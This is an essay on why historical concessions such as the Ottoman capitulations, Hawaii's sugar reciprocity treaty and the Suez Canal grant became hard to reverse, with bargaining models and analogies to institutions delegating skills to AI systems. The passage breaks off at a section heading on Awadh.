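# Why concessions that looked reversible became irreversible, and which of the causes apply to skills handed to AI

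## What it means for a concession to be reversible

A concession is a right or function that one party, the ceding side, grants to another, the holder, while keeping its own authority, at least on paper. Rulers and states have granted many concessions to foreigners, such as the privilege of trading at a low duty, a base for a garrison, the right to dig and run a canal, and the management of a customs house. Many of these grants left the ceding side a way to take them back, but when it tried, it quite often found that it could not, or that it could do so only by accepting losses nobody had expected.

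AI delegation means giving an AI system work or decisions that people previously handled. Those who delegate usually assume they could take them back if they had to. Some of the rulers who granted concessions assumed the same, and the reasons they were wrong may or may not apply to AI delegation.

### Two senses of "reversible"

A concession is revocable in law if its terms allow the side that granted it to withdraw it. It is reversible in practice if that side could withdraw it now, survive the consequences, and do the work itself or through someone else. A concession can be one without being the other. For example, a strong state can cancel a weak company's ninety-nine-year lease whatever its terms, while a weak state may be unable to end a contract that comes up for renewal every month.

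One can test whether a grant is reversible by asking what the ceding side would lose or have to pay if it withdrew today, and whether it could do the work itself. These losses and payments are the cost of exit. If they are more than the ceding side can bear, it is dependent on the holder. The result of this exit test can change over time, so a grant can pass when the ruler signs it and fail thirty years later with its text unchanged.

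### The Ottoman capitulations

The Ottoman capitulations were grants by which the sultans let foreign merchants live and trade in the empire. The word comes from the Latin for chapter headings and does not refer to surrender. The main privilege was extraterritoriality, the right of foreigners to answer to their own consuls or courts instead of the local ones. Its legal root was *aman*, a protection that Muslims could extend to outsiders who asked for it and promised peace. *Turkish Capitulations Begin* (Langenheim, 2022) lists what the sultans wanted in return: scarce goods such as silver bullion, woollen cloth, tin and steel, more customs revenue, and sometimes a Christian ally.

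These grants were highly revocable. The sultan could retract one when he judged that the foreigners had broken their pledge of friendship or overstepped their privileges. In the French grant of 1673, the sultan's oath held only while the French ruler stayed firm in his friendship (Palquest's online transcription, *Capitulation entre l'Empire Ottoman et la France, 1673*). A capitulation also lapsed when the sultan who had signed it died. His successor could decline to renew it if he thought that the nation's merchants had abused their rights, according to a legal history, *Extraterritorial Consular Jurisdiction in the Ottoman Empire*. *The Capitular Regime in the Contemporary Age and Its Abolition* (Cassano, 2022) describes two centuries of periodic renewal. Benoit's *Étude sur les capitulations entre l'Empire ottoman et la France*, an 1890 French legal study that is openly contemptuous of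 Islam, counts up to sixteen renewals between 1535 and 1740. Cassano notes, however, that the parties never ratified the first text of the 1530s, and that the first French capitulation to take effect dates from 1569.

The turning point came in 1740, when Sultan Mahmud I gave France a capitulation of 85 articles and, against the custom of his predecessors, bound his successors as well as himself. According to Benoit, he was repaying France for its help in the empire's recent peace with Russia and Austria. Augusti (2011), in *From Capitulations to Unequal Treaties*, treats this as the moment when France turned a concession into a contract binding both sides. Cassano dates the end of renewal by each ruler to the same text.

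The change took some decades to have an effect, though. In the preface Mahmud still calls himself the distributor of crowns to emperors, which suggests he did not think he was giving anything up. According to *Extraterritorial Consular Jurisdiction in the Ottoman Empire*, European and American governments began to oppose the old practice directly only at the end of the eighteenth century. They argued that a bilateral agreement could end only with the consent of both parties. We can only guess why the Porte (the Ottoman government) had agreed to one. One possible reason, suggested in the same work, is that the sultans had lived with several legal systems side by side for so long that writing this one into a treaty seemed harmless.

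Other states soon gained the same privileges as France. Denmark obtained its capitulation in 1756 and Prussia in 1761, and eventually even Brazil had one. Most-favoured-nation clauses, which entitle a state to any better terms that another state receives, spread the French privileges further. A seventeenth-century sultan could let one nation's grant lapse while the others went on trading. Under these clauses, each power could claim any privilege that another still held, so the Porte could withdraw a privilege only by taking it from all of them at once.

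At the Congress of Paris in 1856, which ended the Crimean War, the Porte's representative, Ali Pasha, asked the powers to abolish the capitulations, complaining of "a multiplicity of governments in the Government". Cavour, the prime minister of Sardinia, supported him, but the privileges stayed. Benoit could still describe the text of 1740 as in force in 1890. The French jurist Pélissié du Rausas, writing in 1902 and cited in a British volume in the Qatar Digital Library, held that the Ottoman legislator could not decide the rights of foreigners in Turkey because a convention settled them. According to *Extraterritorial Consular Jurisdiction in the Ottoman Empire*, the long duration of the privileges and the powers' resistance to ending them arguably made them customary law in the region, so their age also counted against the Porte. They ended for good only with the Treaty of Lausanne in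 1923.

Despite this ending, the early sultans made a sensible bargain from a position of strength, and anyone who had applied the exit test in 1569 would have agreed. *Tarihin Tarihsizleştirilmesine Örnek Olarak Kapitülasyonlar* (2015), a Turkish article on how people misread the capitulations, objects to the assumption that the sultans meant from the start to favour foreigners over their own subjects. That assumption leaves out the grants' origin in *aman*.

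### What made the grants look safe

The oldest reassurance that a concession could be reversed was its renewal by each ruler. Benoit notes that the Arabic word for such agreements meant a momentary truce. Nineteenth-century treaties relied on dates instead. In 1861 Britain and the Porte signed a commercial treaty, printed in The Edinburgh Gazette on 2 August, that capped Ottoman import duty on British goods at 8 per cent. Its closing articles set a term of twenty-eight years. Either government could give a year's notice after fourteen years and again after twenty-one, and either could ask for a new tariff every seven years. If neither asked in time, the old tariff ran for another seven years.

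That made the tariff reversible, but giving notice on it would have left the consular courts unchanged, because Article I of the same treaty confirmed the privileges of British subjects under the capitulations "now and for ever". Cassano explains that governments saw trade terms as temporary because economic conditions change, while the rules on the status of foreigners normally had no end date.

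Even the fixed-term part of the concession outlasted its term. The twenty-eight years ended in 1889, but eighteen years later the Ottoman government still needed the powers' permission to raise its customs duty from 8 to 11 per cent. In May 1907, the British government confirmed that its ambassador had signed a protocol allowing the increase for seven years (Hansard, 1907). The consenting governments reserved the right to reopen the matter unless the Ottoman government met all its engagements, which included spending 100,000 Turkish pounds on customs buildings (FCDO, 1909).

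A different reassurance ties the end of a grant to a condition instead of a date. Augusti quotes the lawyer Alexander Wood Renton, who in 1933 called extraterritorial jurisdiction a provisional system that states should abandon once the conditions that justified it had ceased. For the Ottoman Empire, the condition was a system of justice that Europeans would accept. The Ottoman government began its reforms in 1839 and set up mixed boards of local and foreign traders to hear commercial cases from 1840, but European jurists went on calling Ottoman justice corrupt and uncivilised. The problem was that the holders of the grant decided whether the condition had been met. British governments made a similar promise when they described their occupation of Egypt, which began in 1882, as temporary.

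All these devices gave the ceding side a right to leave at some point, but none of them reduced what it would lose by leaving then.

### Hardening, and other reasons why a grant lasts

A concession hardens when running it makes it harder to withdraw. The fact that a concession has lasted two centuries is weak evidence that this has happened. The ceding side may be satisfied because the grant still does what it wanted. It may be keeping the grant out of habit and never have asked for it back, even though withdrawal would be easy. Or the holder may have an army and be willing to use it to keep the concession.

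We can usually tell these cases apart by asking what would happen if the ceding side withdrew the concession. A satisfied ceding side would lose a benefit but could manage without it, and one acting from habit would hardly notice. Force is harder to tell apart from dependence, because withdrawal would badly hurt a threatened state as well as a dependent one. To separate them, we can compare withdrawal on the first day with withdrawal today, against a holder of the same strength. If the holder would have sent the same gunboats both times, the concession has not become harder to reverse, and the ceding side was never free to withdraw it.

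The Ottoman concessions seem to have lasted for a mixture of reasons. Satisfaction and habit could explain the sixteen renewals, but renewals reveal almost nothing about what would have happened if the empire had refused. Force was already a factor by 1672, when a French envoy quoted by Benoit, the chevalier d'Arvieux, wrote to Louis XIV that the moment was right to demand anything one liked, since the grand vizier greatly feared a break with France. In the nineteenth century the balance of arms moved much further against the empire, and the treaties can't show how much of the persistence came from that alone. But some of the growing difficulty of ending the concessions does look like hardening. The treaty form gave the powers a legal ground for refusing to end them, and the most-favoured-nation clauses turned a quarrel with one power into a quarrel with all.

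A concession can also pass one half of the exit test and fail the other. By the later nineteenth century the Ottoman state had new commercial codes and courts of its own, so it could probably have judged foreigners' lawsuits, though not to the foreigners' liking, but it could not withstand the reaction of the foreign powers. In other concessions, the holder would leave without resistance, but the ceding side no longer has anyone who can do the job.

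### What the mistake costs

Suppose that a grant yields the ceding side 10 now. Later it yields either another 10, with a probability of 0.7, or a loss of 60, with a probability of 0.3. The ceding side finds out which of the two it faces before it has to decide whether to withdraw. The value of the grant then depends on the cost of exit:

- If withdrawal is free, the grant is worth 10 + 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 17.
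- If exit costs 30, it is worth 10 + 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 30 = 8.
- If the ceding side cannot withdraw at all, it is worth 10 + 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 60 = −1.

The terms, benefits and odds are the same in each case, and only the exit cost differs. A ruler who believes he can withdraw freely values the grant at 17. If he turns out to be unable to withdraw, the grant was worth 18 less, or −1, and he should have refused it. Each extra unit of exit cost lowers the grant's value by 0.3, until he would rather take the loss than leave. The grant stops being worthwhile once exit costs reach about 57.

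The gap of 18 has two parts. Suppose the ceding side may leave without penalty but must decide before it learns how things will turn out. The later stage loses 11 on average (0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 60 = −11), so it takes the first 10 and leaves. The grant is then worth 10 to it, which means that being able to leave is worth 11 and being able to learn the outcome before deciding is worth another 7. Economists call the value of keeping a choice open option value. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, studied the decision whether to develop a natural area that no one could afterwards restore. They showed that even a decision-maker with no dislike of risk should count the loss of options as a cost. Claude Henry (1974), in *Investment Decisions Under Uncertainty*, showed that planners who replace uncertain outcomes with their averages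 will favour the irreversible choice too strongly.

A ceding side may still have reason to bind itself, because permanence is valuable to the holder, who may give something in return. For his 1740 concession, Mahmud I got French help with a peace. In the example, a ceding side that gives up any right to withdraw would need 28 at the start instead of 10 to do as well as one that can withdraw freely. The danger is that the ceding side gives permanence away without noticing, because the text still has an exit clause. There is no warning in the first stage, since the yield is 10 whether or not the ceding side can still withdraw.

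### Four causes, and who cedes what to an AI system

Four causes explain much of why concessions became irreversible in the historical cases. Someone builds infrastructure, such as a railway or a canal, that can't be moved and is worth little outside the arrangement. The ceding side stops doing the work and loses the forces or skills it would need to start again. People on the ceding side whose income or standing depends on the concession defend it against their own government. Debt gives creditors a claim on the ceding side's revenue and a reason to keep control of it.

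Under AI delegation, the ceding side is a person or institution, such as a programmer, a radiologist, a hospital or a tax office. They keep their authority on paper, much as the sultan did. The radiologist still signs the report and the tax office still issues the ruling. They can also generally cancel the service, often at a month's notice, so most AI delegation is revocable in law, but whether it is reversible in practice is an open question. A hospital could apply the exit test by asking what it would lose if it switched the system off today, and whether its own staff could read the scans.

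The people who decide on a concession are often not the ones who give something up. The hospital's managers sign the contract, but the radiologists lose practice at the skill, so the managers may not notice that leaving is getting harder. A sultan who granted away jurisdiction, by contrast, was giving up his own authority.

The holder is harder to identify, because it could be either the AI system that does the work or the firm that usually owns the system, sets its price and can alter or withdraw it. Which one matters depends on the cause. In a dispute over prices, sunk investment or debt, the firm matters, since only the firm can bargain or lend. For the loss of skills, it hardly matters who owns the system. If a hospital runs a freely downloadable model on its own machines, it has no firm to negotiate with and nobody can cut it off, but its radiologists may still get out of practice.

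## Sunk infrastructure and the shift in bargaining power

A concession can change each side's bargaining power in the next negotiation. The political scientist James Fearon's *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power* (1996) models this with two states dividing a territory, where the more territory a state holds, the more likely it is to win a war. The model does not include infrastructure, but it shows exactly when one concession leads to another.

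### Yielding slice by slice

In each period, state A announces a division of the territory, and state B either accepts it or goes to war. If B accepts, both keep their shares for that period and start the next from the new division. If B fights, the winner takes everything for good, and both sides suffer losses from the war. A's chance of winning depends on what A held in the previous period. So B can fight now at the old odds, but if it gives something up, it will face worse odds in the next period.

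Suppose the whole territory yields 1 per period, and both states value each period 10 per cent less than the one before, so owning everything for ever is worth 10. Fighting a war lowers B's payoff by 1. A's chance of winning equals its share of the territory, and each state starts with half.

- If B fights at once, it expects 0.5 × 10 − 1 = 4.
- If A demands 51 per cent and B accepts, B gets 0.49 now. Next period it could still fight, which would then be worth 0.49 × 10 − 1 = 3.9, or 3.51 after discounting. The total is 4, so B may as well accept.
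- If A demands 52 per cent, the same sum gives 0.48 + 0.9 × 3.8 = 3.9, so B fights.

A therefore demands exactly 51 per cent, then 52 per cent, and so on, an approach strategists call salami tactics. In general, each slice is the cost of war to B multiplied by (1 − δ)², where δ is the weight a state puts on the next period, here 0.9. After forty slices A holds 90 per cent and fighting is worth nothing to B, which would rather give up the rest than fight for it.

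B makes no mistake by yielding each time. It knows the odds and costs of war and can see where the demands are heading, but no single concession is worth fighting over. Foresight still makes B tougher. If territory had no effect on the odds, B would accept a demand for 60 per cent in the first period, and A could hold that share for ever. Because territory does affect the odds, B gives up only one point at a time and takes ten periods to lose as much, but it keeps losing territory after that.

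Whether the process stops depends on how much each slice adds to A's strength. If an extra point of territory raises A's chance of winning by only half a point, A's demands level off at 70 per cent. There B expects 0.4 × 10 − 1 = 3 from fighting and also 3 from keeping its 30 per cent for ever. Fearon calls this case "defence dominance" and finds that almost any starting division leads to the same stable balance. If an extra point of territory instead raises A's chance by two points, the slices start smaller, at about half a point, but each is about 5 per cent larger than the last until B is gone. The starting division matters in this case, because A would have been the one making repeated concessions if it had begun with less than 40 per cent.

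The danger of granting a concession therefore depends less on its size than on how much it strengthens the holder in the next round of bargaining.

### When the weaker side fights

War never breaks out in this model as long as A can ask for small enough pieces and the odds shift smoothly. It can break out if one more piece of territory would make A suddenly much stronger.

Suppose A and B each hold half of a territory worth 10 in total. A has the better army, so its chance of winning a war is 65 per cent, and war costs each side 1. A expects 5.5 from a war and 5 from keeping its half, so it wants more. The next strip of land contains a mountain pass that would raise A's chance to 95 per cent. If B fights now, it expects 0.35 × 10 − 1 = 2.5. If it gives up the strip, it gets at most 0.5 this period. After that, a war would cost it more than it could expect to win, so A could take the rest.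 B therefore fights rather than give up the strip.

Both would have done better with a permanent 60–40 division, worth 6 to A and 4 to B. A would gladly promise to stop at 60, but nothing would hold it to that promise once it had the pass.

In Fearon's second route to war, the states can't divide the stake finely enough, so even the smallest possible concession is too big. The political scientist Robert Powell objected in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) that this isn't a separate cause. Two states that both want a single island could draw lots for it, weighted by their chances of winning a war, and both would be better off because they would avoid the damage of fighting. They don't because neither can trust the loser to accept the result, so the obstacle is again a promise that nobody can enforce.

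Powell explains wars like the one over the pass with a condition that also covers preventive wars and wars in which striking first is an advantage. Bargaining breaks down when power shifts by more in one period than the two sides save by not fighting. In the pass example, the value of war to A would rise from 5.5 to 8.5, or 7.65 after discounting, a gain of 2.15. The territory is worth 10 and the two sides expect 5.5 and 2.5 from fighting, so they would save 2 by not fighting. They fight because the gain is larger than this saving.

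Powell also corrects one of Fearon's results. In Fearon's version, even a tiny jump in the odds leads to war if the states care enough about the future, because the losses from war are a fixed amount, which becomes trivial next to an endless stream of benefits. If war instead destroys a fraction *d* of everything, the jump has to be at least *d*/(1 − *d*) to cause war. That is 11 percentage points for a war that destroys a tenth of the territory's value and 50 for one that destroys a third, and few mountain passes would shift the odds that much.

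So we should expect a weaker side to refuse a large, sudden loss of leverage but accept a long run of small ones. The small losses are probably more dangerous for anyone who thinks they can always stop later. The model is a limited guide to concessions, though, because its only alternative to agreement is war and its only source of leverage is arms. Railways and mills leave the armies as they were but change what each side would lose if the arrangement ended.

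### Whose capital is trapped

A relation-specific investment is spending on assets that are worth much less outside one relationship. Examples include a railway to a single mine and perhaps a data centre built for a single customer. Once someone has made such an investment, the other party can demand better terms because the investor no longer has a good alternative. Economists call this the hold-up problem.

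Suppose a planter is considering building a sugar mill that costs 100 and lasts ten years. It would earn 20 a year selling to one favoured market and 5 a year selling anywhere else. Leaving interest aside, the planter won't build unless the deal leaves at least 10 a year. Once the mill is built, any deal that leaves more than 5 a year is better than selling elsewhere. So a buyer can take at most 10 of the 20 by bargaining before the mill is built, but almost 15 by bargaining afterwards.

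In the best-known version of this story, the foreign investor loses bargaining power after it builds. Raymond Vernon, a Harvard economist, called this the obsolescing bargain in *Sovereignty at Bay* (1971). A company deciding where to open a copper mine can choose among several countries, so the host government offers low taxes and a long lease. Once the company has dug the mine, it can't move the shafts. The government can then raise taxes, rewrite the lease or take over the mine, and the company will accept much worse terms before it abandons its investment.

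If Vernon is right, sunk infrastructure should make a concession easier to withdraw, because the holder can't pull its capital out and the host gains leverage over it. That would count against the idea that canals and railways made concessions irreversible.

*Host-MNC Relations in Resource-Rich Countries* (Chichilnisky-Heal and Heal, 2015) models how both sides are affected by the share of the resource rent (the market price less the cost of extraction) that the foreign company takes out of the country. Up to a certain share, both sides gain when the company gets more, because it then invests more and there is more rent to divide. Beyond that share, the host loses. The turning point falls as the host country develops and needs the company's skills and money less. A deal that suited the government when it signed will therefore tend to look too generous later, and both sides know this from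 the start.

Companies that expect to be held up take precautions. Chichilnisky-Heal and Heal point to "stability agreements", which make the terms extremely difficult to revise, and to bilateral investment treaties, which limit the host country's power to change a deal. They add that the hold-up problem gives the company a reason to influence the host's domestic politics by whatever means it has.

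Karl Sauvant and Louis Wells centre their reply to Vernon on these protections. They argue that investment treaties now protect the investor, so governments can no longer count on the bargain turning in their favour. A foreign investor who thinks the host government has broken its obligations can take it to an international tribunal. The mine still can't be moved, but the government may have to pay compensation if it takes advantage of that.

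Chichilnisky-Heal and Heal suggest that a poor country may sign away its strongest bargaining advantage because other poor countries have already done so. If none sign, all keep their freedom. Once a few sign to make themselves more attractive, the others have to follow, and all may end up worse off than if none had signed. Much as in Fearon's model, each country's decision can be sensible and the outcome still bad.

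Vernon's argument and the reply to it both concern capital that the concession holder owns. The result is quite different when the grantor builds up the sunk capital.

### Hawaii's sugar

In the 1870s Hawaii was an independent kingdom with a small sugar industry, and the United States was its obvious customer. Sumner La Croix, an economic historian at the University of Hawaiʻi, puts the American tariff on sugar at between 20 and 42 per cent from 1850 to 1870, which limited how much the islands could profitably grow. In 1874 sugar interests helped elect King Kalākaua over Queen Emma, who leaned towards Britain, and he immediately sought a trade agreement with the United States.

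The United States and Hawaii signed the treaty in January 1875, and it took effect in 1876 (U.S. Government, *Convention between the United States of America and His Majesty the King*). The United States agreed to admit unrefined Hawaiian sugar, rice and some other products duty-free, and Hawaii did the same for a long list of American goods. In Article IV, the king also promised that, while the treaty lasted, he would not lease any port or territory to another power or give any other nation the same duty-free privileges. After seven years, either side could end the treaty with twelve months' notice.

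Legally, this concession was about as easy to revoke as any. Hawaii had given up some customs revenue and some freedom in foreign policy, both for a limited time. If the king had withdrawn at the outset, the planters would have gone back to a duty they had already paid for decades.

By La Croix's figures, the treaty raised sugar exports to the United States from 21 million pounds in 1876 to 114 million in 1883 and 224.5 million in 1890. Planters spent heavily on land and irrigation. Plantation employment grew from 3,921 in 1872 to 20,536 in 1892 while the native Hawaiian population was still falling, so the government let planters bring in contract workers, first from China and then from Japan and Portugal. The native Hawaiian share of the population fell from about 90 per cent in 1872 to about 45 per cent in 1890.

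The land and ditches could not be moved from Hawaii, but they were worth far less without duty-free entry to the American market, which only Congress could grant. The United States could have bought its sugar elsewhere. Bargaining power runs the other way in Vernon's copper mine example, because a host government can take over the mine, run it and sell the copper to anyone.

La Croix and Grandy (1997), in *The Political Instability of Reciprocal Trade*, argue that the normal operation of the treaty gradually worsened Hawaii's bargaining position. Each new mill was a sensible investment for the planter who built it, but it also raised what the kingdom would lose if the treaty lapsed.

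The treaty's first seven years ran out in 1883, and from then on Hawaii could lose it at a year's notice. American opponents wanted to end it, and in January 1884 the Senate Committee on Foreign Relations reported on a resolution to give notice. The committee recommended that the Senate postpone the matter indefinitely, so the treaty stayed in force.

In December 1884 the United States and Hawaiʻi signed a plain seven-year extension of their reciprocity treaty. The American Senate then added a clause that the University of Hawaiʻi at Mānoa's *December 6, 1885* calls controversial. The clause, printed in the U.S. Government's *Supplementary Convention to limit the duration of the Convention respecting commercial reciprocity*, gave the United States the exclusive right to enter the harbour of Pearl River, now Pearl Harbor, and to keep a coaling and repair station there. It has no end date of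 its own, though La Croix treats the right as lasting only as long as the treaty.

Kalākaua opposed it. In July 1887 his opponents at home forced him to accept a new constitution and a new cabinet, and in September voters elected a pro-American government. He ratified the extension in October. According to Alfred Castle's *U.S. Commercial Policy and Hawai'i, 1890–1894* (1999), sugar interests pressed the king to give way over the harbour.

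Here the sunk capital had an effect that Fearon's model leaves out because it treats each state as a single actor. The planters had more to lose from the end of the treaty than the king did, and the harbour they gave up for it was not theirs. So some of the most powerful people in Hawaii had a strong interest in meeting the United States' demand.

### The McKinley Tariff and the overthrow

In 1890 Congress passed the McKinley Tariff, which let raw sugar from every country into the United States free of duty and paid American producers a bounty of two cents a pound. This ended Hawaii's advantage over other foreign growers.

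The United States had not broken the treaty. It had promised to admit Hawaiian sugar free of duty and still did so, and nothing in the text obliged it to tax sugar from other countries. It was therefore free to make Hawaii's preference worthless, while Hawaii had promised in Article IV not to give other nations the privileges it gave the Americans. Hawaii could not respond by leaving, either. The extension had taken effect in November 1887, so Hawaii could not give notice until November 1894, and the treaty would have run for another year after that.

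The McKinley Tariff took the preference away, which shows roughly what losing it cost. La Croix reports that the value of Hawaii's merchandise exports fell from $13 million in 1890 to $10 million in 1891 and $8 million in 1892, a drop of almost 40 per cent. Castle adds that by the summer of 1892 sugar was selling below the cost of production, and land values and bank deposits had fallen sharply. If Hawaii's government had ended the treaty itself, the losses would have been larger, because its planters would have had to pay whatever American duty then applied.

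The tariff also gave the planters a new reason to want annexation, because the bounty went only to producers inside the United States. At two cents a pound, the bounty on Hawaii's 1890 sugar exports would have been about $4.5 million a year, more than a third of the value of everything Hawaii sold abroad. According to Castle, many planters and businessmen who had opposed annexation now thought it was the only lasting solution.

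James Blaine, the American secretary of state, saw an opening. In 1891 he offered Hawaii an equal bounty in return for a permanent treaty and a permanent naval station at Pearl Harbor. He also wanted Hawaii to make no treaty with another power without first informing Washington, and to let the United States land troops to restore order when it thought American lives or property were in danger. Set beside the growth of the sugar industry, the requests look like this:

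| Period | Sugar exports to the United States | What the United States obtained or asked for |
|---|---|---|
| 1875–76 | 21 million lb (1876) | No port or equal trade privileges for any other power, for seven years |
| 1884–87 | 114 million lb (1883) | Exclusive use of Pearl River harbour while the treaty lasted |
| 1891 | 224.5 million lb (1890) | A permanent base, a check on Hawaii's treaties and a right to land troops |

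The demands grew along with the dependence, as they do in Fearon's model when each concession greatly strengthens the other side. However, three rounds are not much evidence, and American interest in the Pacific was growing for other reasons.

The last round also ended differently. Kalākaua died in January 1891, and his sister and successor, Queen Liliʻuokalani, rejected Blaine's proposal completely. This is roughly what we would expect from Powell's condition when a ruler faces a large, permanent loss of power instead of another small one. But she was in no position to fight the United States, and many of the richest people in her kingdom wanted what she had refused.

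In January 1893 the queen proposed a new constitution that would have restored some of the monarchy's powers. A group of American residents overthrew her, with what La Croix calls the "incautious assistance" of the American minister and troops from an American warship. A commissioner sent by Washington to investigate reported, in a document published by the U.S. State Department, that these troops were doing military duty for the new Provisional Government and that the American flag was flying over the government building. The new government asked for annexation at once but had to wait until 1898, when the Spanish-American War raised the islands' strategic value.

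Historians disagree about whether the United States meant the tariff to undermine the kingdom. Castle argues that it did not, and finds that Hawaii hardly came up in the debates in Washington. William McKinley, then a congressman, wanted free sugar because he had promised western voters a lower cost of living. Blaine wanted something in return for free sugar, and hoped to use it to win markets in Latin America for American farmers and manufacturers. Their compromise let the president bargain over tariffs on sugar, molasses, coffee, tea and hides, with countries like Brazil and Cuba in mind.

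The Wilson-Gorman Tariff of 1894 restored the duty on foreign sugar, and with it Hawaii's old advantage. By then a republic had replaced the queen. Despite the suspicious timing, Castle traces the duty's return to Louisiana's sugar planters, the Treasury's need for revenue and a Senate angry with President Cleveland, who had opposed annexing Hawaii.

Castle's account of how the tariff passed seems right as far as it goes, and it rests on a public record that others can check. Readers may still be wary of the family name, since Castle directs the Samuel N. and Mary Castle Foundation, and Castle & Cooke was one of the five firms that came to dominate Hawaiian sugar. An official American paper that accompanied the annexation treaty, also published by the U.S. State Department, called the change of government "entirely unexpected". That is weaker evidence, because a government that had helped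 arrange a coup would have written the same thing.

La Croix and Grandy call the American conduct of 1890 opportunistic, which is a milder charge than plotting. A country can act opportunistically by ignoring the harm it does to a partner who can't retaliate. Castle's account supports the milder charge, because Blaine made his demands in 1891, after the tariff had hurt Hawaii. The Americans probably didn't pass the tariff to weaken Hawaii, but they tried to take advantage once it had.

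The dispute about motives matters less for reversibility than it seems, because the planters' capital was exposed to any decision Congress made about sugar, whatever the reason. If Castle is right, the case is in a way more worrying, because Hawaii would have lost control of its economy through a quarrel about voters in the American West.

Cuba offers a partial comparison. It won duty-free entry for its sugar under the McKinley Tariff, and Castle reports that its exports to the United States rose from $62 million in 1891 to $79 million in 1893. The tariff of 1894 ended the arrangement, trade fell rapidly, and a revolt against Spain began in 1895. Castle thinks the lost market prepared the way for the revolt. But Cuba had already fought one long war for independence, so the lost market can't have been the only cause.

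Sunk capital can't have been the whole reason in Hawaii either. American troops were ashore in 1893, but the United States would have been strong enough to take the islands in 1876. If we compare withdrawal on the first day with withdrawal later, part of Hawaii's weakness was there from the start. Between 1876 and 1893, the kingdom developed an economy that could not do without the American market and a class of planters who would rather lose the kingdom than that market. In a talk summarised by JHC Hawaii, La Croix described the treaty and the growth of sugar as the foundations of both the 1887 revolt and the overthrow. That seems about right, since both were necessary but not sufficient.

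### What the contract leaves open

Hawaii's trouble in 1890 came from something the treaty didn't mention. In *Contracting Sovereignty* (2009), the political scientists Alexander Cooley and Hendrik Spruyt built a theory of agreements between states around such gaps. Spruyt summarizes the theory in *Patterns of Regional Integration in Europe and North America* (2009).

In the economics of the firm, companies that make relation-specific investments in each other expect to be held up, meaning that the other side will exploit their dependence to demand better terms. One solution is for one company to buy the other. The equivalent between states is empire, which is often too costly or unacceptable, so states sign contracts instead. A complete contract tries to settle every contingency in advance, while an incomplete one leaves some terms for later, often because the parties can't foresee everything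 over a long relationship. It then matters who holds the residual rights of control, meaning the right to decide whatever the contract leaves open.

In Spruyt's example, one state grants another control of some territory for oil production. If the land later turns out to be useful as an airfield, the benefit goes to whichever state holds the residual rights. That state will bargain hard when the two renegotiate and can expect better terms, even if it is much weaker in other respects. The United States has found this with its military bases abroad. It pays for runways and barracks that it can't take home, while the host keeps sovereignty over the ground, so much weaker countries have driven hard bargains. In July 2005 Uzbekistan expelled the Americans from their base there, after Russia had signalled that it would offer a security relationship with less interference in Uzbek affairs.

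A holder with large sunk capital and an army can therefore still be at a disadvantage. The Uzbek case also shows how much bargaining power depends on having another partner to turn to. Spruyt expects incomplete contracts to last as long as both sides gain from them or the states lack alternatives.

Hawaii was the host of a naval station, so by this reasoning it should have had a strong bargaining position. It did hold the residual rights over the harbour, but Congress held them over the American tariff, and the two governments had linked the harbour to the tariff. Hawaii had also given up its alternatives at the beginning, when the king promised in Article IV to lease no port to any other power. In 1876 this must have looked like the smallest concession in the deal, as no other power had a lease to lose, but it ruled out a rival bidder when Hawaii most needed one.

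Spruyt adds that the side holding the residual rights has the most trouble making credible promises, and that small states will hesitate to sign unless a stronger partner limits its own power, for instance by giving those rights to a third party. Nobody did this for Hawaii. The Suez Canal dispute of the 1860s did go to a third party, but that party was not really neutral.

### The Suez award of 1864

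Said Pasha, who governed Egypt under the sultan, granted the Suez Canal concession to the French promoter Ferdinand de Lesseps in the 1850s. His company was to dig the canal and operate it for ninety-nine years after it opened. It also received land along the route and the right to build a freshwater canal. The Egyptian government agreed to supply most of the labour, which in practice meant forcing peasants to dig.

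Said's successor, Ismail, wanted the land back and the forced labour ended. By then the company had been digging for several years. By Vernon's reasoning, Ismail was in a strong position, because the company couldn't move the canal to another country and an unfinished canal would earn no tolls.

Ismail got most of what he wanted, but he had to pay for it. The two sides submitted the dispute to the French emperor, Napoleon III, who ruled in 1864 that Egypt owed the company 84 million francs: 38 million for the labour, 30 million for the land and 16 million for the freshwater canal and its tolls. Egypt thus paid the equivalent of over two-fifths of the company's 200 million francs of share capital to recover part of what it had granted for free.

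The legal scholar Jason Yackee, in an abstract on the Legal History Blog (2016), calls the Suez Canal case long forgotten and treats it as an early example of investor-state arbitration. It came nearly a century before the 1959 treaty between Germany and Pakistan, which most specialists would name as the origin of the field. ICCA, an international arbitration body, lists the case (*Affaire du Canal de Suez*) under compensation, legitimate expectations, forced labour and the principle that parties must keep their agreements. Investors therefore had much the same protection long before the modern treaties that Sauvant and Wells have in mind, but it depended on a powerful home government instead of a right to sue.

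In Spruyt's terms, the agreement to arbitrate gave Napoleon III the residual rights. He decided how much Egypt owed for breaking its promise to supply forced labour, and he ruled the country where much of the company's money came from. The company's sunk capital gave Egypt leverage, but Egypt could not use it freely because France backed the company.

Egypt had also invested in the company through Said, who had taken a large block of its shares, which Ismail sold to Britain in 1875. If the company had collapsed in 1864, Egypt would have lost both its investment and the canal. Both sides therefore had reason to finish the work, which may be part of why Ismail agreed to pay.

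Yet the award did let Egypt take back the land and withdraw the forced labourers, whom the company had to replace. Withdrawal was expensive, but Egypt could pay for it and still get the canal, which opened in 1869. Egypt did not recover control of the canal itself, however, until it nationalised the company in 1956. Hawaii could not have bought its way out in the same way. Compensation can settle a claim for land or labour, but the planters needed preferential access to the American market, and no award could have obliged Congress to keep it.

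## Loss of the ceding side's own forces and skills

A ceding side can become dependent on the holder even when nobody builds anything. Once the holder has taken over the work, the ceding side is paying both the holder and its own people, who now have little to do, so it spends less on its own people. The best of them leave for other employers, and the rest get out of practice and train no successors. If the ceding side then withdraws the concession, it has to go without the work until it has trained new people. A state that has handed over its defence could be attacked before then.

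The subsidiary alliances of India are the clearest examples. Under these treaties an Indian ruler gave up an independent foreign and military policy and paid for troops of the East India Company, the British trading company that by then governed Bengal.

### Three ways to lose an army

A ruler who relies on foreign troops can lose his military power in three ways. A treaty can limit how many soldiers he keeps (disarmament), his own army can decay because it has nothing to do (atrophy), or the foreign troops can turn on him (takeover).

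When a treaty requires disarmament, the ruler can see that in the text before he signs. Atrophy appears in no treaty and can go on for decades while he remains formally free to keep any army he likes. A takeover requires hired troops with aims of their own, but an army with nothing to do will decay however loyal the foreign troops are.

### Awadh

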